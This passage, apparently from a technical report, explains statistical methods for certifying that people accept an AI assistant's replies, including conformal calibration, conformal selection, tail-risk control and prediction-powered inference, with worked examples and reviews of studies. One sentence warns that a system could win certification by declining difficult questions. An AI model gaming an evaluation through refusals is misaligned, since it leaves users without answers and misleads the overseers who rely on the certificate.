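The unanimity rule needs at least 14 raters to certify one reply at τ = 0.80, and the assistant writes new replies all the time. With conformal calibration, the developer can put a lower bound on a new reply's acceptance rate without asking anyone about that reply. The developer measures how much the proxy overestimated acceptance on replies that people have already judged, then lowers the proxy's estimate for the new reply by a margin that covers most of those errors.

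### Split conformal prediction

Suppose for now that the developer can find out p(x) exactly for some replies. The usual version of the method, split conformal prediction, then has five steps:

1. Fix a proxy that gives each output x a predicted acceptance rate f(x).
2. Draw n calibration outputs at random from the system's stream and find p(x) for each.
3. Compute the proxy's overestimate, f(x) − p(x), for each one.
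4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new output, subtract the margin from f(x).

With 99 calibration outputs and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.12 and the proxy predicts an acceptance rate of 0.93 for a new reply, the lower bound on the reply's acceptance rate is 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81, just above the threshold.

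If the new reply and the 99 calibration replies are exchangeable, the new reply's unknown error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. It is no larger than the margin exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. So the bound is at or below the true acceptance rate at least 90% of the time. The proof assumes nothing about the proxy's accuracy, and a poor proxy gets a large margin. It does require new replies to come from the same stream as the calibration replies, which may stop being true after the system changes.

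The guarantee holds even for small samples. At α = 10%, nine calibration outputs are enough, and the margin is the largest of their nine errors. But the 90% coverage is an average over calibration samples. With 99 calibration outputs, the share of new outputs covered varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

### Three things an interval can cover

The example bounds p(x), the acceptance rate in the whole population. Conformal methods can also predict one random person's rating or the average rating of a small panel. These three targets differ even if the proxy is perfect. In the table, a reply's acceptance rate is exactly 0.80, and the proxy is assumed to predict it without error.

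| Target | Calibration label | Range needed for 90% coverage of this reply |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's rating | One yes or no | No to yes |
| Average of a panel of 3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Average of a panel of 25 | A share of 25 | About 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Population's acceptance rate | p(x) itself | 0.80 only |

A panel of three accepts this reply unanimously 51.2% of the time and by two votes to one 38.4% of the time. These total 89.6%, so the range has to extend down to 1/3. A wide interval for one person or a small panel can therefore reflect disagreement among people rather than a weak proxy.

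### What studies of language-model judges have covered

The main experiments with conformal prediction for language-model judges use the first two targets and concern quality scores from 1 to 5, not acceptance. An interval on that scale can be at most 4 points wide.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals from the probabilities that three judges, including GPT-4o mini, gave to each possible score. For 1,600 news summaries, the intervals were meant to contain the average score of three raters, and most methods came close to the intended 90% coverage. With GPT-4o mini and a method called R2CCP, the average interval was 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.62 for coherence. Results were much worse on four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each, where coverage ranged from 69 to 99% depending on the method and judge. The interval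 with the highest coverage was 3.95 points wide, so it excluded almost none of the possible scores.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that the low coverage came from too few calibration cases. Sample size alone cannot explain it, because conformal coverage averages at least 90% over random splits at any sample size, and they averaged over 30 splits. More likely, some methods fitted a predictor to the same cases they used for calibration. This would be the mistake described earlier for prediction-powered inference, and it has the largest effect in small samples. Coverage rose, in one case from 86 to 96%, when the ends of the intervals were rounded to scores that raters could give.

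*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar procedure with judges that read both images and text. On 5,717 answers to visual tasks, each scored by one person, the intervals from one judge covered 90% of scores but were 3.05 points wide on average, or 76% of the scale. After rounding, 68.8% of the intervals spanned more than three quarters of the scale. Two of the other conformal methods returned the whole scale for every answer.

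The same judge and method gave intervals only 0.68 points wide on a set of image captions whose labels were averages over several people. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to a clearer task and cleaner labels. Averaging also changes the target from one person's opinion to a panel's, which varies less. The narrower intervals therefore do not show that the judge predicted individuals better, and the study cannot separate the effect of the changed target from those of the clearer task and cleaner labels.

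The judges also overrated the worst answers, which is a dangerous error for a certificate. Answers that people scored 1 received scores 0.9 to 2 points too high on average, depending on the judge. A single margin for all outputs can therefore be too small for the worst ones. Kumar and colleagues calibrated separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, which narrowed the intervals for easy tasks by 17% and raised coverage on hard tasks from 96.7% to 98.2%. Our developer could compute separate margins for replies about forms, health and legal disputes, but each kind would need its own calibration outputs.

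Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used the rounded average of three people's scores as the target for each of 240 summaries. Their sets of possible scores contained the target 93 to 100% of the time, but included 2.8 to 5 of the five scores on average. They recommend treating a wide set as a warning about the individual summary, because set size correlated at 0.58 with the judge's error when they pooled all judges and criteria.

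That recommendation goes further than the method supports. Each set contains every score within a fixed margin of the judge's score, so for a given judge, criterion and margin, the set's size varies only when the margin extends past the end of the scale. If the margin is 1, a judge's score of 3 gives three possible scores and a score of 5 gives two, however hard the summary was to judge. Pooling also mixes criteria with large errors and criteria with small ones, and those with large errors get larger margins by construction. Within single criteria, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34.

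A developer with several judges can combine them before calibrating. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) takes a weighted average of the endpoints of the judges' intervals, then computes a new margin on cases set aside for calibration. The guarantee comes from this last step and holds for any weights fixed in advance. But when Kumar and colleagues combined the score probabilities from three judges, the intervals were wider than those from the best judge alone.

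### When the calibration labels are estimates

The developer can't observe p(x) directly and has to estimate it by asking people about each calibration output. If 25 randomly chosen adults judge a reply with an acceptance rate of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 0.08. Calibrating on such estimates bounds the share of yeses from another panel of 25, rather than p(x) itself.

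Label noise usually makes the margin too large. If the proxy's errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, a margin of 0.12 implies that the measured errors have a standard deviation of 0.094. The raters' sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.08, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.049 for the proxy's own error. With exact labels, the margin would have been about 0.06, and the bound in the example would have been 0.87 instead of 0.81.

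But noise can also make the margin too small. Suppose the proxy is exact for 85% of replies and 0.30 too high for the rest. With exact labels and a large calibration sample, the margin for 90% coverage would be 0.30. If every label has a standard error of 0.08, some of the overrated replies look less overrated than they are, and the margin falls to about 0.27. The bound then fails for all of the overrated replies, so its coverage is 85% instead of 90%.

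Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) study this problem in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* for questions with any number of possible answers. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that could be the true one. Their method predicts a distribution of answers and includes in the credal set every distribution within a calibrated distance of it. For a yes-or-no question, the acceptance rate p(x) determines the distribution, so the credal set is an interval for p(x). Theirs is the closest published method to what a certificate for a single output needs.

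They tested it on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On average, coverage of the 100 people's answer shares at least met the target. In simulations where they knew the true distributions, the sets covered those distributions in almost every setting, even when each calibration label was a single answer. The sets shrank as the number of answers per case grew.

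For a guarantee about the true distribution, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that label noise changes a case's error by less than ε, except with probability δ. The developer then calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the margin. With small panels, this lowers the bound a lot. If α is 10% and δ is 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε of 0.24 for 25 raters, which would lower the bound in the example from 0.81 to below 0.57.

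Yes-or-no ratings allow a less demanding correction. Suppose a fresh panel of 25 rated the new reply. The median of a binomial count is less than one away from its mean, so at least half the time the panel's share of yeses would be less than 0.04 above the true rate. If the true rate is more than 0.04 below the calibrated bound, the panel's share would therefore also be below the bound at least half the time. This means the true rate can be more than 0.04 below the bound at most twice as often as the panel's share is below it. If the developer calibrates at 5% and subtracts an extra 0.04, the bound on p(x) fails at most 10% of the time. With 99 calibration outputs, calibrating at 5% means using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

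Even so, this method needs far more human ratings than a certificate for average acceptance. Ninety-nine outputs with 25 raters each require 2,475 judgments. The developer's 300 judgments would cover only 12 outputs, but calibrating at the 5% level takes at least 19 outputs. Conformal calibration therefore makes sense only for a developer who will reuse the margin on many new outputs.

### Calibrating on individual opinions

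Developers often reduce several people's ratings to a majority vote before calibrating. The guarantee then applies to the vote and can fail for individual opinions. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found such a failure in diagnoses of skin conditions. When they calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage, coverage of the experts' own annotations was about 10% too low.

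Their solution, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces each vote with a label drawn at random in proportion to the annotators' answers. If 20 of 25 people accept a reply, its label is "yes" with probability 80%. The developer draws one label per calibration output, then runs the standard procedure, which keeps its 1 − α guarantee.

The result depends on which labels are drawn, so Stutz and colleagues also try using several labels per output. But each calibration output then appears several times and the new one only once, so the cases are no longer exchangeable. The proof for this version averages p-values across the sets of draws. In each set, the p-value of a possible label is its rank among the calibration cases, counted from the least plausible and divided by n + 1. The average of several p-values may not be a valid p-value, but twice the average is. The guaranteed coverage therefore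 falls to 1 − 2α, or 80% when α is 10%, although the observed coverage stayed close to 1 − α in their simulations. A third version uses part of the calibration data to correct the average and raises the guarantee to almost 1 − α.

All these guarantees cover a label drawn from the annotators' combined answers, which for acceptance is one person's yes or no. Certifying that p(x) is at least 0.80 requires an interval for the acceptance rate itself.

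*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) builds credal sets from the same kind of data. The method scores each candidate distribution by the average plausibility the model gives to answers drawn from it, and keeps the distributions that score above a calibrated cutoff. For a yes-or-no question where the model favours yes, this gives a lower bound on the acceptance rate. With a limited number of annotators, the guarantee again covers their combined answers and assumes that the same annotators would judge the new case.

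### When raters or requests repeat

That assumption matters if one panel of 25 judges all 99 calibration outputs. The panel may by chance be more lenient than the population, which would make every bound too high by about the same amount. At an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a correlation of r = 0.2 between judgments by the same person, the panel's leniency varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.16/25), or 3.6 percentage points. Giving each output its own random panel avoids the problem but requires many more people.

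Repeated raters also cause problems when predicting one person's rating. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) distinguishes between predicting another observation from someone already in the data and predicting one from someone new. A certificate about a population concerns new people, whose ratings are not exchangeable with a pool in which each rater appears 50 times.

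Dunn and colleagues restore exchangeability by drawing one observation at random from each person. This keeps the 1 − α guarantee but reduces 1,000 judgments from 20 people to 20 observations. Repeating the draw and averaging the p-values uses more of the data but again lowers the guarantee to 1 − 2α, though actual coverage is usually near 1 − α. Pooling the data with equal weight for each rater guarantees coverage only as the number of raters grows without limit. Dunn and colleagues recommend repeated draws when the guarantee must hold at the actual sample size.

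Outputs can come in groups too. The collection used in the judge studies has 16 summaries of each article, and Gupta and Kumar used eight summaries of each of 30 articles. If a researcher splits the summaries at random, the same articles appear in both the calibration and the test data, so good coverage on the test data is weak evidence about new articles. Our developer should treat several replies to the same request as one group.

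### Why coverage does not certify the outputs one clears

A developer with a valid margin will want to clear every reply whose lower bound reaches the threshold. At α = 10%, about 100 of 1,000 new replies can have acceptance rates below their bounds. If the developer clears 300 replies, those could include all 100, making a third of the certificates false. In general, the false share among cleared replies can be as high as α divided by the share of all replies that the developer clears.

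This danger is realistic because a proxy that overrates a reply also makes the developer more likely to clear it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 replies have an acceptance rate of 93% and the other 800 have a rate of 70%. The proxy scores 900 replies correctly but gives the other 100, all from the weaker group, a score of 0.93. With a margin of zero, 90% of the bounds are correct. But at a threshold of 0.80, the developer clears the 200 good replies and all 100 overrated ones.

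The developer could use a stricter α, but the number of calibration outputs needed grows quickly. To have a 90% chance that all 1,000 bounds are correct using the Bonferroni method, the developer would calibrate each bound at α = 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration outputs.

### Controlling the share of false certificates

Conformal selection provides a less demanding guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of false certificates among those the developer issues. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) introduced the method, and *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) adapted it to the outputs of foundation models.

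For any cutoff on the proxy's score, let b be the number of calibration outputs that score at least that high but fall short of the required acceptance rate. With n calibration outputs and 1,000 new ones, a slightly cautious estimate of how many new outputs would be cleared by mistake is

1,000 × (b + 1)/(n + 1).

The developer chooses the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is at most 10% of the new outputs that would be cleared. With 499 calibration outputs, the developer can clear the top 300 new ones if b is at most 14, since the estimate is then at most 1,000 × 15/500 = 30, which is 10% of 300. About 150 calibration outputs would score that high, so roughly 9% of those may fall short. If the calibration and new outputs are exchangeable, the false discovery rate is at most 10% at the actual sample size. A small calibration sample makes the method coarse. With 99 calibration outputs,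 the estimate is at least 10 even when b is zero, so the developer has to clear at least 100 outputs or none.

This version again requires knowing whether each calibration output's p(x) reaches the threshold. With 300 single judgments, the developer can instead count a reply as a mistake if one randomly chosen adult would reject it. A false discovery rate of at most 10% then means that people would accept at least 90% of the cleared replies on average, though the share who would accept some individual replies could still be well below 90%.

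In the invented table, 60% of replies are about forms, and people accept 93% of them. About 180 of the 300 judgments would therefore be about forms. If the proxy ranks these replies highest, the developer can clear all 600 or so new replies about forms as long as at most 17 of those 180 people rejected the reply they saw. There would be 17 or fewer rejections roughly nine times in ten.

The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so keeping it at 5% does not certify that at most 5% of a particular set of cleared replies were cleared wrongly.

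### Judging only when the proxy is confident

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a judge that compares two responses and gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a calibrated cutoff. Other cases go to a stronger judge or remain undecided. Sheng and colleagues describe the aim as ensuring agreement with human preferences.

To apply the idea to acceptance, the developer lists possible cutoffs in advance, from strictest to most lenient. At each one, it uses human judgments of replies above the cutoff and the exact binomial rule to test whether average acceptance among such replies reaches the required level. It stops at the first failure and uses the last cutoff that passed. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because a false certificate is possible only if the first cutoff with true acceptance below the required level passes its test, which happens at most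 5% of the time.

This certificate is harder to get. The earlier rule for a 90% threshold allows at most 11 rejections in 179 judgments. Replies about forms would pass under that rule about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 90% under conformal selection. The developer would have to collect more judgments of high-scoring replies to improve the chance of passing.

Certifying each of the remaining 400 replies at a 90% threshold by the unanimity rule would take 11,600 human judgments, and most of the replies would fail because acceptance of the health and legal replies is well below 90%. The developer would do better to pass those requests to human staff than to pay for ratings of the assistant's answers.

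## Certifying the share of outputs that pass and the least accepting groups

Certifying replies one at a time is expensive, and a developer may not need to know which ones are good. It could instead claim that at least 95% of the assistant's replies would each be accepted by at least 80% of the population.

### Acceptance rates that nobody observes

If the developer knew p(x) for each sampled reply, it would need only 59 random replies that all reached 80%, by the same arithmetic as the unanimity rule. But it sees only the votes of a few people, and the share of a small panel that accepts a reply can be well above or below p(x). Suppose every reply has an acceptance rate of 85% and ten people judge each one. At least eight of the ten will accept about 82% of the replies, so the other 18% will appear to fall short of 80% even though every reply exceeds it. If every reply instead has a rate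 of 78%, about 62% of them will appear to reach 80% even though none does. Sampling more replies doesn't correct these errors, because it only estimates the wrong share more precisely.

Real panels can be even noisier. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the study of AI replies on mental health, attributes only about 27% of the variance in a single expert's ratings to true differences between replies. Averaging three experts' ratings gave reliabilities of 0.22 to 0.56, where 1 means no noise.

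How often raters on a panel agree reveals more than the panel averages do. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of flipping many different coins twice each. If a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and the rest split, almost every coin must be fair, even though the raw averages suggest that half the coins always land the same way. If p is a reply's acceptance rate, t judgments per reply reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ across replies, and nothing else about how acceptance rates are distributed. One judgment per reply therefore reveals only average acceptance.

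Maximum likelihood gives a better estimate by finding the distribution of acceptance rates that makes the observed vote counts most likely. The psychologist Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s, using scores on short tests. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, measure the error by how far acceptance rates would have to move, on average, to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With raw averages from panels of t people, this error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, however many replies people judge. With maximum likelihood, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t when panels are small and replies are plentiful. But Tian and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4t), which is 2.5 points for panels of ten. An error of that size could move many replies across the threshold, so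 these methods are better for describing a system than for certifying it.

### A test based on unanimous panels

A valid test does not need to estimate the distribution at all. The developer draws n random replies, shows each to m fresh raters and issues the certificate only if everyone accepts. If the claim is false, more than 5% of replies have acceptance rates below 80%, and each of those gets a unanimous panel with probability less than 0.8ᵐ. At best, everybody accepts all the other replies. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at most

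(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8ᵐ)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives the required samples.

| Raters per reply | Replies | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 165 | 330 |
| 5 | 88 | 440 |
| 10 | 66 | 660 |

The 299 single judgments just fit the developer's budget, but the test almost never certifies a good system. If every reply had an acceptance rate of 95%, the claim would be comfortably true, yet the system would pass only about twice in ten million tries. A system would need an average acceptance rate of about 99.93% to pass 80% of the time.

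Allowing rejections does not solve this while each reply has one rater. With single judgments, we can estimate only the average acceptance rate. That average could be nearly 99% even if 5% of replies were accepted by just under 80% of people, as long as the other 95% were accepted by everyone. Certification therefore requires evidence that the average is above 99%. Allowing one rejection raises the sample from 299 to 473, and a system with 95% acceptance on every reply still has almost no chance of passing.

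Two raters per reply are enough in principle to show that at most 5% of replies have acceptance rates below 80%. If the average rate is 95%, a larger share can fall below 80% only if rates vary across replies with a standard deviation of at least 3.4 points. Such variation makes two judgments of the same reply agree more often than judgments of different replies, but the effect is so small that ruling it out would take around 10,000 replies, or 20,000 judgments.

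Larger panels require fewer total judgments if the developer allows some rejections in each. Suppose 25 people judge each reply, and the reply passes if at least 20 accept it. A reply with an acceptance rate just under 80% passes about 62% of the time, so if the claim is false, a random reply passes with probability at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.62, or 98.1%. If all 155 sampled replies pass, the developer can issue the certificate with an error rate below 5%. A system with 95% acceptance on every reply would earn the certificate 83% of the time. The test takes 3,875 judgments, about 13 times the developer's budget.

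The developer could also allow a few panels to fail and apply the exact binomial rule to the number that pass. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same rule to bound the success rate of AI agents on whole missions.

Research on comparing two AI models also favours larger panels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. Most evaluations use much smaller panels, though the best size for a certificate depends on the threshold and the required share.

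### Filtering replies with a rater model

A rater model can screen out bad replies before anyone sees them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, choose the screening cutoff so that the worst outputs stay within a stated limit. Each output has a human score for how bad it is, such as its toxicity, and a machine score that predicts the human score. The method controls either of two main risk measures. Value-at-Risk at 95% is the score that 95% of outputs do not exceed, and Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) at 95% is the average score of the worst 5%.

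The procedure starts with a random sample of prompts:

1. Generate several candidate responses to each prompt, and have people score them all.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the candidates whose machine scores are below it, and record the worst human score among those kept.
3. Estimate the chosen risk from these recorded scores, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the loosest cutoff at which the risk plus the margin stays within the limit, provided that every stricter cutoff also does.

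In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the machine score predicts the human score poorly, but the system then has to generate more responses.

The estimate in step 3 is an L-statistic, a weighted average of the scores after sorting them. For CVaR at 90% with 300 prompts, it is simply the average of the 30 worst scores. At the 95% confidence level the margin is 1.645 standard errors, and the standard error for CVaR at level β is

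(1/(1 − β)) · (standard deviation of the scores, after raising every score below the β-quantile to that quantile) / √n.

The factor 1/(1 − β) is 10 for the worst tenth and 20 for the worst twentieth, so rare failures need many more prompts.

The paper's theorem for L-statistics holds only as the number of prompts grows, although its introduction promises finite-sample guarantees. Two alternatives hold at any sample size. The simpler one, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in effect assigns the worst possible score to a share √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of outputs, where δ is the allowed error rate and n is the number of prompts. At δ = 5% and 300 prompts, that share is 7.8%, so the method gives no useful guarantee about the worst 5% of outputs.

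Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts with the language model Llama 2 7B, using 6,000 of them to set the cutoff. Every version kept the risk within the limit on the remaining prompts, and the L-statistic version needed the fewest extra responses. But the "human" scores came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rather than from people, and the machine scores came from a deliberately biased version of Detoxify. With up to 32 candidates per prompt, collecting human scores for the 6,000 prompts could take 192,000 ratings. The experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how well a rater model would screen for people's opinions.

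For acceptance, the score can be the share of a panel that rejects the reply. If the average rejection rate among the worst 5% of replies (the CVaR) is at most 20%, then at least 95% of replies reach 80% acceptance. CVaR has the advantage that noise from small panels can only raise its true value, so a limit that holds for panel scores also holds for the underlying acceptance rates. The noise can still make a good system fail. When every reply has an acceptance rate of 95%, the CVaR of panel scores is 15.4% with 25 raters per reply and 22.5% with ten. With one rater per reply, the CVaR stays within 20% only if at least 99% of judgments are acceptances, as in the 299-reply test.

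The method also counts a refusal to answer as harmless. Our developer should have people judge refusals like any other reply, because otherwise a system could get certified by declining difficult questions.

### Correcting a quantile

Prediction-powered inference can estimate quantiles without changing the system. For each candidate value θ, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with the share of the pool whose proxy scores are at or below θ. It then corrects this share using the labelled sample, by adding the share of human scores at or below θ and subtracting the share of proxy scores at or below θ. The confidence interval for the 5% quantile contains every θ whose corrected share is close enough to 5%. This guarantee, too, is only asymptotic. In a test on gene activity, showing that the median exceeded a given level took 764 laboratory measurements instead of 900, or 15% fewer.

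A developer who has already fixed the threshold at 80% needs only one such share. With the panels of 25, the developer would use PPI to estimate how often panels pass and check that the lower bound exceeds 98.1%. This is likely to save few human verdicts because, as with averages, a proxy's correlation with those verdicts tends to fall when nearly everything passes. Estimating how a quantile depends on features such as a reply's length is harder. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) reports that standard PPI is difficult to compute for this problem and can give unnecessarily wide intervals. The paper's smoothed version generally gave shorter ones.

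Conformal tail risk control and PPI for quantiles both concern how scores vary across outputs and don't identify who disagrees. Replies that 80% of adults accept count as successes, even if the same 20% reject every one.

### Certifying ten groups

Suppose the developer names ten groups of adults and wants to certify that average acceptance reaches 80% in each. If it issues a separate certificate for each group, with at most a 5% chance that any is false, the Bonferroni method allows each group an error rate of 0.5%. Each group then needs 24 raters, all of whom must accept. A single certificate stating that all ten groups pass needs only 14 raters per group, again all accepting, because every test must succeed and each can therefore use the full 5% error rate. The groups may overlap, so a 70-year-old woman can count towards the results for both women and older adults.

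The single certificate needs fewer raters per group than separate certificates, 14 instead of 24, but it is much harder to get. If acceptance is 95% in every group, all 14 raters in a given group accept 49% of the time. Assuming separate samples, this happens in all ten groups less than once in a thousand tries. With separate certificates and 24 raters per group, about three of the ten groups would pass on average.

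Allowing some rejections helps here too. If the developer divides its 300 judgments equally among the ten groups, each group can have up to two rejections among its 30 judgments, and all ten groups pass 12% of the time. With 57 judgments per group (570 in total) and up to six rejections in each, all ten pass 79% of the time.

### Correcting the proxy within each group

A proxy needs a separate correction in each group because its errors can differ between groups, as they did when the simulated respondents always gave the majority answer. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that sharing a correction across groups causes bias even when the errors differ only mildly. Applying the shared correction first and then measuring the remaining error within each group does not help, because the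 shared part cancels out.

Groups can safely share other information. To assess one group, Emmenegger and colleagues use the other groups to learn a curve that converts proxy scores into expected human ratings, then correct the converted scores with that group's own judgments. They prove that, once λ is tuned, this improves precision in large samples only if the relationship between proxy scores and human ratings is not a straight line. It therefore doesn't help when the proxy score is only yes or no, because a straight line can fit any two points.

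The researchers applied the method to 72 comparisons of how chatbots answered election questions when users stated different races or political affiliations. Each comparison had 40 labelled pairs of answers, with five human ratings per pair. Converting the scores narrowed the intervals, but the true values are unknown, so the study cannot show how often the intervals contained them. In a separate experiment that used one language model's ratings in place of human ones, coverage was worse when the researchers tuned λ on 20 to 40 labels, and fixing λ at 1 improved it.

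The smallest groups usually gain the least from a proxy, because tuning λ on only a few judgments adds noise. The proxy in the 200-judgment table makes an estimate less precise when there are fewer than about 50 judgments, so it would hurt the estimate in a group of 30. Part of a proxy's overall correlation with human ratings may also come from differences between groups, which don't make the estimate within a group more precise.

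In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) show that the gains can be modest. They estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded answers per type. The typical error was 8.2 points without a proxy. With two weak proxies, ordinary PPI raised the error to about 10.5 points, while tuning λ kept it between 8.0 and 8.2. A stronger proxy, with an overall correlation of 0.61, reduced it to 7.4. At best, a proxy with that correlation would have reduced it to about 6.5.

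The tuned version estimated one λ from all the task types together, which avoids much of the noise from tuning on small samples. Our developer could similarly estimate a group's λ from the other groups without biasing the result, as long as it measured the correction within the group itself.

### Smoothing across groups

Kawano and colleagues go further by pulling each corrected estimate towards the value that a model fitted to all groups predicts for it. The weight on the group's own estimate is

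γ = σ²/(σ² + d),

where d is the variance of that estimate and σ² is how much the true group averages vary around the model's predictions. On 68,371 user ratings of chatbot responses, they estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type, using a tenth of the ratings. In the quarter of combinations with the least precise estimates, 95% intervals on the 100-point scale averaged 15 points without a proxy, 12 after correction and 7 after smoothing.

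These narrower intervals rely on the model being right about each group. In the invented table, acceptance among older adults is 73.6%. Suppose the developer has 30 judgments from this group, whose average has a standard error of 7 points, and the model predicts 88% from the other groups. If true averages usually vary around the predictions by 4 points, γ is 16/(16 + 49), or about 0.25. The smoothed estimate will then average about 84%, well above the threshold, even though the group's true acceptance is below it.

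Coverage stayed close to 95% in the experiments, but that is an average over all the combinations, and the intervals for an unusual combination can still be wrong often. The least accepting group is often unusual, so smoothed intervals are a poor basis for certifying it. A developer could use them to decide which groups need more raters, then test each group on new judgments from that group.

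## Extending a certificate to new questions, changed systems and later dates

A certificate covers the population, system and period that the human sample came from. Suppose the assistant starts answering questions about immigration, and nobody has judged any of those replies yet. The proxy's estimates were within two points of human acceptance for questions about forms, health and legal disputes, so the developer would like to trust it on immigration too.

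### Why past agreement is not enough

The three earlier successes would look the same whether people accept 85% of the immigration replies or 60%. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that a simulation's agreement with past studies cannot rule out a systematic error on a new one. This is partly because the model may have seen the past results in training, and partly because researchers seldom choose the past studies at random from the ones they want to generalise to.

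The largest of the cited replications, by Cui and co-authors, covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Replication of main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, which suggests that a proxy tested on questions about forms may do worse on questions about immigration.

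At these rates, a significant simulated result is little evidence that an effect is real. If 20 of 100 candidate effects are real, the simulation gives significant results for about 16 of them and for 66 of the other 80. About 20% of the effects with significant results are then real, the same share as among all 100 candidates. This calculation somewhat understates the simulation's value, since some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. The two rates are also maximums and may come from different models.

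Simulation is easier to justify in exploratory work, where people test whatever it suggests. Human pilot studies are often so small that their results are mostly noise, and a simulated pilot costs almost nothing. Hullman and colleagues consider this use less risky, but warn that most effects in social science are small and that even a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads. In one set of experiments they cite, simulation got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

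*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test so far. It registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in a Baltimore survey before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results. Each simulated respondent was based on a real resident's profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. The predicted and actual rankings of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical predictions from the earlier survey.

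That is good enough for deciding which questions to ask people. The predicted levels were less reliable. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error was 6 points, and eight of the 22 questions were off by more than 10. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, but 37.5% had. Our developer could reasonably use simulated respondents to find the immigration replies people are most likely to reject, and then ask people about those more often, with the weights described earlier. But it could not use the predicted levels to certify a system with a 4.4-point margin.

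### Choosing how many simulated answers to use

A developer with many old questions can do better than assume that past accuracy will carry over. Huang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use old questions to work out how wide an interval from simulated answers has to be. For a yes-or-no question and α = 5%, their method works as follows:

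1. Collect m calibration questions that people have already answered and that resemble the new one.
2. Simulate a large number of answers to each, with the same model and prompt throughout.
3. For each size k, take the first k simulated answers to each question and compute the interval: average ± 1.96 · s · √(C/k). Here s is the standard deviation of the answers and C is a number above 1 that widens the interval.
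4. Find the miss rate at each k, which is the share of calibration questions whose human average falls outside the interval.
5. Choose the largest k for which the miss rate is at most α/2 at that size and at every smaller size.
6. Simulate that many answers to the new question and report the widened interval.

The limit in step 5 is α/2 because the human averages are estimates, and comparing against them may detect only about half of the real misses, as with the panels used for conformal calibration. If even one simulated answer gives too many misses, the method selects k = 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

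Generating more answers can make the interval miss the true value, because it narrows around the model's average. In the paper's example, 40% of people say yes and the model says yes 60% of the time. Without widening, an interval from six answers extends about 39 points either way, so it usually includes 40% but is almost useless. With 23 answers it extends 20 points either way, and just reaches 40% if the simulated average is exactly 60%. With 1,000 answers it runs from about 57% to 63% and misses 40%. Setting C to 2 only delays the problem, doubling the number of answers at which the interval loses the true value from about 23 to 46.

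Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys and 412 mathematics questions from an online school platform. They set C to 2 and report k/C, which they interpret as the number of people the model is equivalent to. A model equivalent to 58 people behaves as if each answer came from one of the same 58 randomly chosen members of the public, so asking it more times can only tell us what those 58 people think.

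| Questions | Model | People it is worth (k/C) | Simulated answers to use (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | GPT-4o, the best of the eight | About 58 | About 116 |
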